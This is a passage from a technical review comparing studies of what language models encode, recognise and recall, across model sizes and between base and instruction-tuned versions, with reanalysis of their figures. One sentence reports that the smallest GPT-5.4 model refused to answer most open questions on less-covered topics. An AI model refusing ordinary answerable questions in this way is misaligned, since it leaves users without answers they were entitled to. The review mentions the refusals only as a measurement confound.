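The 4B model's free answers were wrong 82 times, and the probe gave the correct verdict in 52 of those cases (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's, so it must have made about 30 mistakes on questions that the model got right.

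The 8B model's free-answer accuracy fell because the scoring counted the 113 responses without a YES or NO as wrong. Among the other 1,087 responses, accuracy was 93.7%, close to the forced-choice result. The model was still good at judging the conclusions, but it sometimes failed to follow the format.

The researchers probed the answer token in the 0.6B model but the last prompt token in the two larger ones, so a small part of the change could come from this difference in position. The probe also had little room to improve beyond 0.989. In the other task, about an ant on a grid, Qwen3-1.7B was 52.5% accurate, and a fitted threshold raised this to 70.9%. The threshold problem therefore isn't confined to logic or to the smallest model.

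### Recognising a mythological figure and naming one

A test of factual knowledge seems to contradict these results. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models with 1.2 to about 35 billion parameters. They chose 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, and listed who fills each role in ten cultures, which gave 270 figures. They measured each model in three ways:

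- **Probe:** the model processes a sentence that gives a figure's name and role but not the culture. A linear probe then picks one of the ten cultures.
- **Forced choice:** the model sees the culture, the role and ten names, and picks a name. All ten figures have the same role, so only the culture distinguishes them.
- **Free generation:** the model sees the culture and the role, and has to produce the name.

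On average, the probe was 79% accurate, forced choice 67% and free generation 26%. Random guessing would be 10% accurate for both the probe and forced choice. The table compares the smallest and largest models in the five families with a clear range of sizes.

| Family and size (billions) | Probe | Forced choice | Free generation | Probe minus forced choice | Probe minus free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
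| Llama 3 (1.2 → 8) | 79% → 88% | 20% → 74% | 9% → 25% | 59 → 14 | 70 → 63 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 → 7) | 75% → 80% | 40% → 67% | 12% → 24% | 35 → 13 | 63 → 56 |
| Phi 4 (3.8 → 14) | 83% → 86% | 52% → 86% | 20% → 31% | 31 → 0 | 63 → 55 |
| Yi 1.5 (6 → 34) | 77% → 83% | 42% → 83% | 13% → 26% | 35 → 0 | 64 → 57 |
| Gemma 4 (2 → 31) | 61% → 69% | 41% → 95% | 27% → 43% | 20 → −26 | 34 → 26 |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks with size in every family and closes in none. That is true of the comparison with free generation. The gap to forced choice, calculated here from their figures, disappears in three of the five families and falls to 13 or 14 points in the two whose largest models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across all 18 models, forced choice equals or beats the probe in seven, and six of those have at least 14 billion parameters in total. (The 20% for the smallest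 Llama is too low to take at face value, because that model rarely responded with one of the option letters.)

Even whether the gap between the probe and free generation shrinks with scale depends on the measure. In Llama 3, the gap falls from 70 points to 63, but it rises from 77% to 84% as a share of the model's errors. That share also rises slightly in Qwen2.5, Phi 4 and Yi. Larger models in these families name more figures correctly, but the gap is at least as large a share of their remaining errors.

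Gemma-4-31B has the smallest gap, at 26 points, but the paper's summary by family gives its naming accuracy as 36% instead of 43%, which would make the gap 33 points, almost the same as in the smallest Gemma. The gap is also small partly because the probe did badly. If the probe had been 88% accurate, as it was on Qwen3.6-27B, the gap would have been 45 points. The model was 95% accurate in forced choice, so the probe clearly missed much of what the model encoded.

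### Whether the probe and the question test the same knowledge

The probe predicts the culture from a name, whereas the free question requires the model to produce a name from the culture. Someone may recognise Väinämöinen as Finnish without being able to name him when asked about Finnish mythology, so success at one task doesn't imply success at the other.

Spelling also helps the probe. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names identified the culture 60% of the time, and the probe on the smallest Gemma was not better by a statistically significant margin. A model that has to produce a name has no spelling to use as a clue. Forced choice is the fairer comparison because it shows the model the names and tests the same link between name and culture.

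Chelombitko and colleagues interpret the low naming scores as suppression, meaning that the model encodes the right information but loses it when generating text. In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture and the model gave a wrong name. They also swapped hidden states between prompts about different cultures, and the swap changed the preferred name most often in the last quarter of the layers. But hidden states there are already close to the output, so a swap would probably change the answer whatever caused the original mistake.

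Another of their results fits poorly with suppression. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If a famous name such as Zeus were regularly displacing the right one, the wrong answers should match more often. The model may be unable to retrieve the right name, even though it can recognise it.

The language of the prompt accounts for some of the failures. Counting a figure as known if the model named it in either English or the culture's own modern language raised the share of known figures by 8 points over the better single language. Asking in only one language therefore underestimates what the model can recall, but the increase is small compared with the 41-point gap between forced choice and free generation.

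### A gap that doesn't close in the same way for every task

The logic and mythology tests suggest that forced choice catches up with the probe as models grow. Acharya and colleagues checked this on seven spelling tasks, with three worked examples in each prompt, and found no common trend. When models had to identify the last letter of a word, the gap fell from 42.4 points in the smallest models to 1.3 in the largest. It also shrank with size when they had to count a word's letters, but grew when they had to name the letter before a given one. The gap was near zero at every size when models had to pick out a letter by its position, such as the third, and stayed at about 10 to 15 points in two other counting tasks.

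The steep fall in the gap for the last letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was 99% to 100% accurate in the largest models and any improvement in the answers had to shrink the gap. So the researchers repeated the analysis on the logit scale, which converts an accuracy p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) and stretches differences near 100%. On that scale, 99.7% is as far from 98.4% as 84% is from 50%. The trend for the last letter was then too weak to distinguish from chance. None of the trends for the other tasks was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

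The probe was also close to its maximum on the logic test, so the same conversion is a useful check there. On the logit scale, the probe's lead over the margin falls by about half, from 1.23 at 0.6B to 0.61 at 8B, compared with nine-tenths before the conversion.

Acharya and colleagues also point out that the probe learned from hundreds of labeled words, while the model saw only three examples. A small model may have more trouble than a large one inferring the task from the prompt, which would widen its gap even if it encoded the letter equally well.

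### Invented history and expressed doubt

A model can also fail to express what its own probabilities show. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight small base models treat real and invented historical events differently. They measured each model's perplexity, which is high when a text is unexpected:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the text.

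A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers divided the average perplexity of invented events by that of real ones, so a ratio above 1 means the invented events were more surprising. Separately, they asked the models questions on familiar and unfamiliar topics and counted how often they wrote phrases such as "not sure".

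| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio | Hedging, familiar topics | Hedging, unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (English) | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small (Japanese) | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
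| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The separation between real and invented events grew with size in both families, though it barely changed between the two largest GPT-2 models. Hedging stayed rare, and no model hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics. The eighth model, which the team trained on Classical Chinese, even hedged more on familiar topics (8.3% against 3.5%). Its training texts contain many polite formulas in which a minister claims not to know before giving a detailed answer, and the model imitated them.

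Factors other than size also affected the perplexity ratio. The Chinese model, with 318 million parameters, had a ratio of 2.39, higher than GPT-2 Medium's and far higher than that of the Japanese model of similar size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese model's training texts contain much more history.

This is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than the title suggests. Perplexity comes from the model's output probabilities, so it can't show whether the hidden states contain more. It also measures how expected a text is, not whether it is true. For the two smaller Japanese models, the real events had higher perplexity, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

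Hedging doesn't test knowledge either, since a model can encode the right answer and state it without hedging. The researchers argue that expressing doubt requires explicit training such as RLHF. It didn't emerge in the base models they tested, but they didn't test any models with such training.

### Why size helps some answers more than others

The studies mostly agree once we separate choosing an answer from writing one. In the logic test, the output scores had nearly caught up with the probe's by 4 billion parameters. In the mythology test, forced choice equalled or beat the probe in six of the seven models with at least 14 billion parameters. The exception was OLMo-3.1-32B, where forced choice scored 76% and the probe scored 86%. The probe's scores rose with size in both tests, so where the gap closed within a family, it closed because the answers improved. The spelling results are a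 reason not to extend this to every task.

Free generation can also fail in other ways, which differ between studies. Qwen3-8B left out the required word, the mythology models couldn't produce a name, and the small history models did not tend to express doubt. Only the mythology result suggests a problem with knowledge. Size helps in that case, but slowly. Llama's naming accuracy rose from 9% to 25% as the model became almost seven times larger.

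These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. The smaller Llama models are from version 3.2 and the largest from 3.1, so their training differs. Most of the models in the mythology test, and all three in the logic test's size comparison, had also gone through post-training. If larger models learn more from instruction tuning, some of the apparent effect of size comes from that tuning.

### Models above 35 billion parameters

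Reading hidden states requires the model's weights, so outside researchers can't run these tests on closed frontier models. Even among open models, the comparisons above between probes and matched answers stop at about 35 billion parameters. Wu and Wei found that true and false statements were even easier to separate at 72 billion, but they didn't test whether the models' answers improve at the same rate.

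In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed much larger models to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), along with four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion) trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All six write out their reasoning before they answer. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so the team used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the reasoning so far.

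They compared the probe with two other methods at each point in the reasoning. One interrupted the model and forced it to choose an option. The other had a second language model read the text and judge whether the first model had already settled on an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that relies largely on recall, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with high accuracy almost from the start of the reasoning. For the 1.5B model, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The 7B, 14B and 32B models gave similar results to one another. Early in the reasoning, the gap between the probe and the written text was wider in larger models because they had often settled on an answer before writing it down. But forced answers came closer to the probe as size increased, which fits the logic and mythology results.

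Question difficulty mattered as well as model size. As DeepSeek-R1 worked through problems from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-reading model improved at almost the same rate. The reasoning seems to have helped DeepSeek-R1 reach its answer on these questions.

This gap is mostly one of timing, because the written text eventually reveals the answer. Predicting that answer early doesn't show that the model knows a different, correct one. DeepSeek-R1's training also differed from that of the smaller models. The results extend probing to a model with 671 billion parameters, but they don't establish whether a model of that size still encodes correct answers that it fails to give.

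## Comparing model sizes by what they store, recognise and recall

Outside researchers can't probe closed models, so they compare the models' responses to different prompts. They look for a prompt that makes the right answer as easy to give as possible, then check whether the model also gives that answer to an ordinary question.

This approach separates three abilities. A model has stored a fact if some prompt, however helpful, makes it produce the fact. It recognises the fact if it accepts the right answer and rejects wrong ones. It recalls the fact if it gives the right answer to an ordinary question.

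A gap between these abilities is related to the gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers, because both can arise when information in the model doesn't reach the answer. But the gap between abilities compares one kind of output with another, so it misses anything that a probe can read but no tested prompt brings out. It can also be the larger gap, because a helpful prompt changes what the model computes. For example, a paragraph about a band may lead a model to name the bassist even if a probe can't find the name in the model's hidden states after the question alone.

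The two kinds of gap also overlap. In *Inside-Out*, for example, the probe's lead over Llama's probability of producing the right answer was partly a gap between recognition and recall.

### An early test on OPT

How much of what a model knows can it use after fine-tuning? Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, studied this in OPT, a family of base models, at sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The test had three steps:

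1. **Extract.** The researchers took about 34,000 facts, such as where Barack Obama studied, and checked whether the model's top prediction for the missing name was correct.
2. **Train.** They used 60% of the facts that the model got right to fine-tune it on a new task. Given a question, it had to pick the sentence with the right answer from a set in which the others had a wrong person, place or relation.
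3. **Evaluate.** They tested the model on the remaining 40%. It had already predicted all of these facts correctly, so missing knowledge shouldn't explain its errors.

If *a* is the share of all facts that the model predicts correctly, and *d* is its accuracy on the new task, then

missing facts = 1 − a

known but unusable facts = a × (1 − d)

The remainder, a × d, is the share of facts that the model knows and can use. The share of missing facts shrank as the models grew, while the share of known but unusable facts stayed roughly the same. OPT-125M predicted 34% of the facts correctly, but only OPT-13B, about 100 times larger, could use that many in the new task.

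Kazemnejad and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are no better at applying what they know is stronger than their formula suggests. To use invented figures, suppose a small model knows 35% of the facts and can use 60% of those, which leaves a gap of 14% of the facts that it knows but can't use. If a larger model knows 50% and the gap is still 14%, it can use 72% of what it knows. A flat gap therefore means that the larger model uses a greater share of its knowledge, although the improvement may be small if the gap is only roughly flat.

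Some of the unusable knowledge may also come from the fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned small models from several families on some types of relation and tested them on others. Accuracy fell sharply, although the models had predicted all of the facts correctly beforehand. The final test was also demanding, since the right sentence had to rank above hundreds of alternatives. The prompts in the first step included vectors trained on examples of each relation. These may have encoded the most common answers, so that some lucky guesses counted as knowledge.

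### Reproducing a fact and answering questions about it

A newer test needs no fine-tuning, so it also works on closed models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on it. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and four sizes of the open-weight Gemma 3.

Each fact links two things mentioned in an article. A direct question asks for the one mentioned second, and a reverse question asks for the one mentioned first. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names Bobby Paterson as its bassist.

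| Used to measure | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article's opening, cut off just before the name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same opening, ending with a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowing | The direct question without the article, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowing | The reverse question without the article, in two wordings | Love and Money |

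The article text in the encoding prompts is typically about 100 words long and doesn't contain the answer. It imitates the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining.

Calderon and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt at temperature 1, and another language model graded them. The grade for a prompt is

g = correct responses ÷ (correct + incorrect responses),

which leaves out partly correct and unclear responses. The definitions are then:

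- The model **encodes** a fact if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts.
- The model **knows** a fact if g is above 0.5 for all four questions.

The models always took the encoding tests without reasoning first, since reasoning might let them work out a fact they hadn't stored. The table gives results for direct recall, where the models also answer without reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovers some of the missing facts. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's results.

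| Model | Facts encoded | Facts encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled | Share of failures that involve encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 40.2% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 40.2% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 25.8% | 74% | 93% |

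Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest Gemma to 23% in the largest, while failures to recall an encoded fact became a growing share of all failures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly every fact, but GPT-5 did not directly recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter.

Gemma 1B recalled 6% of the facts it encoded, and Gemma 27B recalled 47%. These figures count against Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that making Gemma larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access. The gap between encoded and recalled facts still widened, because the number encoded rose faster than the number recalled. As in the OPT study, a gap measured as a share of all facts can hide better access to what the model has stored.

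### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A fact counts as encoded if either of two prompts works, but as known only if all four questions do. That difference would produce a gap even in a model that found every prompt equally easy. Suppose each prompt has the same chance *p* of passing and the outcomes are independent. Then

encoded = 1 − (1 − p)²

known = p⁴

| Chance of passing each prompt | Encoded | Known | Gap |
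|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 0% | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 51% | 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6% | 69 points |
| 0.7 | 91% | 24% | 67 points |
| 0.9 | 99% | 66% | 33 points |

This imaginary model is no better at completing an article than at answering a question, yet the gap between its encoded and known scores reaches 69 points. With a 0.9 chance of passing, its scores are close to GPT-5's, which were 95% encoded and 62% known. The gap grows and then shrinks as the model improves, much as it does from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro.

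Independence is the worst case. A model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the other correctly too, and the more the outcomes agree, the smaller the artificial gap. If they always agreed, there would be none. Several checks in the paper's appendices bear on how serious the problem is:

- **Wording.** The researchers ran 104 tests for a difference in success between formal and conversational wordings and found no significant effect. This suggests that neither wording is harder overall. It doesn't show that both succeed on the same facts, which is what matters when a model has to pass both.
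- **Direction.** GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions alone, compared with 65% on all four questions. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore cuts the unrecalled share of encoded facts from 35% to 17%.
- **Threshold.** Raising the required grade from 0.5 to as high as 0.99 left encoding nearly complete in the strongest models and made recall failures more prominent. This makes each prompt harder to pass, but the model still needs one pass to encode a fact and four to know it.
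- **Grading and sampling.** Other ways of treating partly correct responses had little effect on the results. With eight samples per prompt, the share of facts passing each test was stable to within about half a percentage point.

None of these checks applies the same rule to encoding and knowing. The benchmark already contains the prompts for such a comparison, because one encoding prompt is essentially the direct question preceded by the article text. Comparing success on that prompt with success on the direct question alone would use one prompt for each measure and isolate the effect of the context.

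Reverse questions also test whether a model can go from the bassist to the band. Both encoding prompts lead from the band to the bassist, and a model may have learned that link without being able to reverse it. Earlier research found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure known as the reversal curse.

Calderon and colleagues respond with multiple-choice versions of the questions. Given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models therefore seem to recognise the link in both directions but have more trouble recalling it in reverse. However, the wrong options differ between the two directions and may be easier to rule out in one.

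The encoding score could also be too high because a model can guess some answers from the 100 words of context. The team used a language model to filter out easy completions. A stronger control would use articles written after each model's training ended, since a model could complete those only by guessing or reasoning.

GPT-5 still appears to have a real recall gap, but perhaps half as large as the main result suggests. Even the 17% may be somewhat too high, because it compares passing one of two encoding prompts with passing both wordings of the direct question. For Gemma, how the gap changes with size is uncertain until someone scores encoding and recall by the same rule.

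### Judging answers the model wrote itself

Recognition can be useful even when a model does not usually give the right answer. Song and colleagues tested this by sampling 128 answers to each question from a base model and having the same model judge each answer once. Their relative gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering by these judgements, divided by the largest gain possible and averaged over questions. The table gives their results for four sizes of Qwen2 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and factual questions (Natural Questions). The models judged each mathematics answer by writing a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10, and each factual answer with a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect".

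| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 26.2% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics: gap | 0.6 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Mathematics: relative gap | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 14.3% |
| Facts: accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Facts: gap | −0.1 points | 0.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

In mathematics, the relative gap rises with model size, while the absolute gap peaks at 1.5B. Song and colleagues propose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families. In Llama 2, the relative gap rose from 0.4% at 7B to 12.2% at 70B, but in Qwen1.5 it fell from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B.

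The trend also depends on how the models judge answers. When Qwen1.5 judged mathematics answers with a single word, the relative gap was 16% at 7B, −16% at 14B and 19% at 72B. A negative gap means that filtering made the answers worse. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 also showed no clear trend with size, but the three Llama 2 chat models did.

The smallest models gained almost nothing when they had to write a justification. Song and colleagues suggest that judging an answer requires a minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. But Qwen2 0.5B gained 3.4 points with one version of the single-word method, so it had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and may just have been bad at writing justifications.

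In a further experiment, the researchers changed the size of the model writing the answers and the model judging them one at a time. The gap grew with a larger judge but shrank with a larger writer, presumably because the larger writer's remaining errors were harder to spot. When a model judges its own answers, making it larger has both effects, so the gap can grow or shrink.

On factual questions, filtering hardly helped at any size. Song and colleagues argue that producing and judging a factual answer both depend on whether the model learned the fact in training, so judging adds little. But the method can't detect a fact that the model recognises but never produces, because filtering needs at least one correct answer to keep. The samples that Gekhman and colleagues drew often contained none. The near-zero gap shows that these models could not improve their factual answers by filtering them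 with single-word judgements, but they may still recognise facts they can't recall.

### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

To see how recognition and recall of the same fact develop, researchers need to control how often it appears in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did this with 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact in different words, and fine-tuned a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

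After each pass through the sentences, the team tested generation ("What is the cure for this disease?") and verification ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). The models had not trained on either type of question.

In every model, verification improved before generation, so for a time the model could reliably confirm a fact but almost never produce it. Generation then caught up in most models, and sooner in the larger ones. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap between the two when training ended. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the sentences, fell steadily throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

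Guessing gets 50% of verification questions right but almost no generation questions, so the gap between the two is meaningful only where verification accuracy is clearly above 50%. The false statements may also have been easy to reject. In the control questions, the researchers paired an invented name with a real one, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model might reject that pairing because only one of the names is familiar, without remembering what Hoibalbali cures.

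Verification also survived later training better than generation did. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification fell more slowly and levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. The gap between verification and generation can therefore reopen after it has closed, which matters for any comparison between a model and a further-trained version of it.

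In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. The training sentences did not include any statement that the old answer had become false. A recognition test that checks only whether a model accepts the right answer would miss this problem, so the test should also include plausible wrong answers and outdated ones.

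The results are consistent with two thresholds of exposure, with recognition needing less than recall. A fact can then be in one of three regimes:

- **Neither:** the model has met the fact too rarely to recognise or recall it.
- **Gap:** the model recognises the fact but can't yet recall it.
- **Both:** the model recognises and recalls it.

Davidson and colleagues used real facts with different amounts of coverage to look for the same pattern in closed models. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Older events tended to be in the "neither" or "gap" regime and recent ones in "both". Share prices, which the researchers expected to have the most coverage, reached "both" earliest, while lottery numbers never fully reached it.

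GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When verifying scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. That is 34 points higher, but guessing would average 50% on verification. Rescaling verification so that guessing counts as zero lowers 84% to 68% and roughly halves the gap, to 18 points.

### Why a gap can widen and then close

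The three regimes could explain why studies of different model sizes find opposite trends. In the experiments with invented facts, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to learn a fact. If the same is true in pretraining, both thresholds fall as models grow, and facts move from "neither" to "gap" and then to "both".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test has 100 facts. Ten of them appear 10 times in the training text, 50 appear 100 times, 30 appear 1,000 times and ten appear 10,000 times. Suppose also that recall always needs ten times as many appearances as recognition.

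| Model | Appearances needed to recognise | Appearances needed to recall | Facts recognised | Facts recalled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Small | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Medium | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Large | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Both abilities improve at every step and the ratio between the thresholds stays the same, but the gap grows from 10 to 50 and then falls back to 10. It is widest when most of the facts lie between the two thresholds. Comparing only the tiny and medium models would therefore suggest that size widens the gap, while comparing only the medium and large models would suggest that size narrows it.

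In the mythology test by Chelombitko and colleagues, the gap between recognition and recall seems to widen with model size, if forced choice counts as recognition and free generation as recall. The difference between the two scores grew from the smallest model to the largest in all five families with a clear range of sizes, for example from 32 to 55 points in Phi 4 and from 29 to 57 in Yi 1.5. Many of the mythological figures are probably rare in training text, so larger models may have learned enough to recognise them but not to name them.

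GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 seem to be past the size at which the gap peaks, since Davidson and colleagues found wider gaps in the smaller versions of both families than in the larger ones. Part of this difference comes from the smallest GPT-5.4 model refusing to answer most open questions on less-covered topics. These refusals lowered its recall score but not its recognition score, because it still answered questions that asked it to verify a fact.

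Results on WikiProfile are similar when recall is compared with encoding instead of recognition. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13.5% in Gemma 3 1B to 40.2% in the 12B and 27B models. It was lower in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those models come from different families and their developers have not published their sizes.

Two thresholds would also explain the results for rare and popular facts, if rare facts fall below both the encoding and recall thresholds in a small model but only below the recall threshold in a large one. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. In Gemma 3 4B, rare and popular facts already differed greatly in how often they were encoded. The WikiProfile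 scoring rule could create a similar pattern, so these results are weaker evidence for two thresholds than the experiments with controlled exposure.

Training on more text could move facts through the regimes, just as increasing model size could. According to Davidson and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the 4B version on 4 trillion, so each fact probably appeared more often in the larger model's training data. Comparing the two doesn't show whether size or exposure caused the change.

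The account may explain the near-zero factual gap in *Mind the Gap*. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts in that test had enough coverage for both abilities to converge, but most facts can't have been in the "both" regime, because the Qwen2 models answered only 7% to 41% of the questions correctly. Those facts could have been in the "neither" regime, or in the "gap" regime without the filtering method detecting it.

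The regimes also don't apply directly to mathematics, where the relative gap kept growing as compute increased. Davidson and colleagues treat factual and computational gaps separately because a model's ability to check a calculation draws on many scattered examples rather than repeated statements of one fact.

No study has followed a single model family through all three regimes with the same training text at every size. Until one does, the recognition score is the best guide to whether a factual gap will widen or narrow. The gap can widen while recognition is still rising quickly, even if recall improves, but once recognition is close to its maximum, any further improvement in recall will narrow the gap.

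## Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Models of different sizes usually differ in their training data too, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in the gap. A difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is easier to explain, because the tuned model has the same architecture and starts from the base model's pretrained parameters. If the test suits both models equally well, any difference in the gap comes from post-training.

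Like Olmo 3 Instruct, most of the tuned models below had also gone through preference training, so the comparisons mostly measure a combined effect.

### How to compare the hidden states of two models

In two unrelated models, the 500th number in a hidden state has no shared meaning. A tuned model starts from the base model's parameters, so its numbers may keep roughly the meaning they had before. Researchers can test this by carrying a probe from one model to the other. A full comparison uses the same items, layer and token position in both models, and measures three accuracies:

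| Probe fitted on | Hidden states from | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Linear readability before tuning |
| Tuned model | Tuned model | Linear readability after tuning (refitted probe) |
| Base model | Tuned model | Whether the old direction still works (frozen probe) |

If the refitted probe is as accurate as the base model's own probe, the information is still readable. If the refitted probe succeeds but the frozen one fails, the information has moved to a different direction.

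Researchers can compare the directions themselves with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(a, b) = a · b ÷ (|a| |b|)

A low value doesn't prove that two probes detect different things. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found pairs of probes with a similarity near zero that worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Their model's hidden states had 8,192 numbers but varied mainly along a hundred or so directions, and the ordinary cosine gives the remaining directions just as much weight. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much the states vary in each direction:

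weighted cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or 0.98, because they differ only in the second number, which hardly varies. In the real data, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

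### When a change of prompt looks like an effect of training

A base model continues text and a tuned model answers questions, so no single prompt suits both. Researchers often give the base model a passage whose next word is the answer, such as a claim followed by "This statement is:". They give the tuned model a question inside its chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's. Any difference in the results may come from the prompt rather than from the tuning.

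Villuri and colleagues met this problem when they ran their logic test on the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Prompt | AUC of the logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base | Text to complete | 0.91 |
| 0.6B tuned | Chat | 0.89 |
| 0.6B tuned | Text to complete | 0.60 |
| 4B tuned | Chat | 0.98 |
| 4B tuned | Text to complete | 0.98 |

Tuning seems to have ruined the 0.6B model's ability to rank conclusions when both versions get the text-completion prompt, but it seems to have changed almost nothing when each version gets its usual format. The 4B model gives the same result either way.

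The small model's misplaced threshold, which biases it towards YES, was present before any post-training. The 0.6B base model already answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. The 4B base model did not have this problem. Its average margin was only 0.2 standard deviations below the cut-off, and its answers were 91.4% accurate. After tuning, the small model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off, but the prompts differed, so it is unclear whether tuning made the bias worse.

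Prompts affect probes as well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes fitted with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For simple factual recall, the truth directions from these two kinds of probe were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers of the same model. Probes fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the presence of an instruction mattered more than its wording. A researcher who gave an instruction only to the tuned model could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of instruction tuning.

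The safest design tests both models on the same plain-text prompt, with a few worked examples to show the base model what kind of answer to give. It then repeats the test on the tuned model using its chat template.

### Where facts are stored, and whether the truth direction survives

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their official Instruct versions and with a version of each that had received only supervised instruction tuning. Other developers trained these supervised versions from the same base models, so they aren't an intermediate stage in the training of the official ones.

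The researchers first looked for the places where each model retrieves a fact. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", after four worked examples of statements marked TRUE or FALSE. The test had three steps:

1. Run the true statement and record every hidden state.
2. Run the false statement and record its hidden states too.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measure how far the output moves from FALSE towards TRUE.

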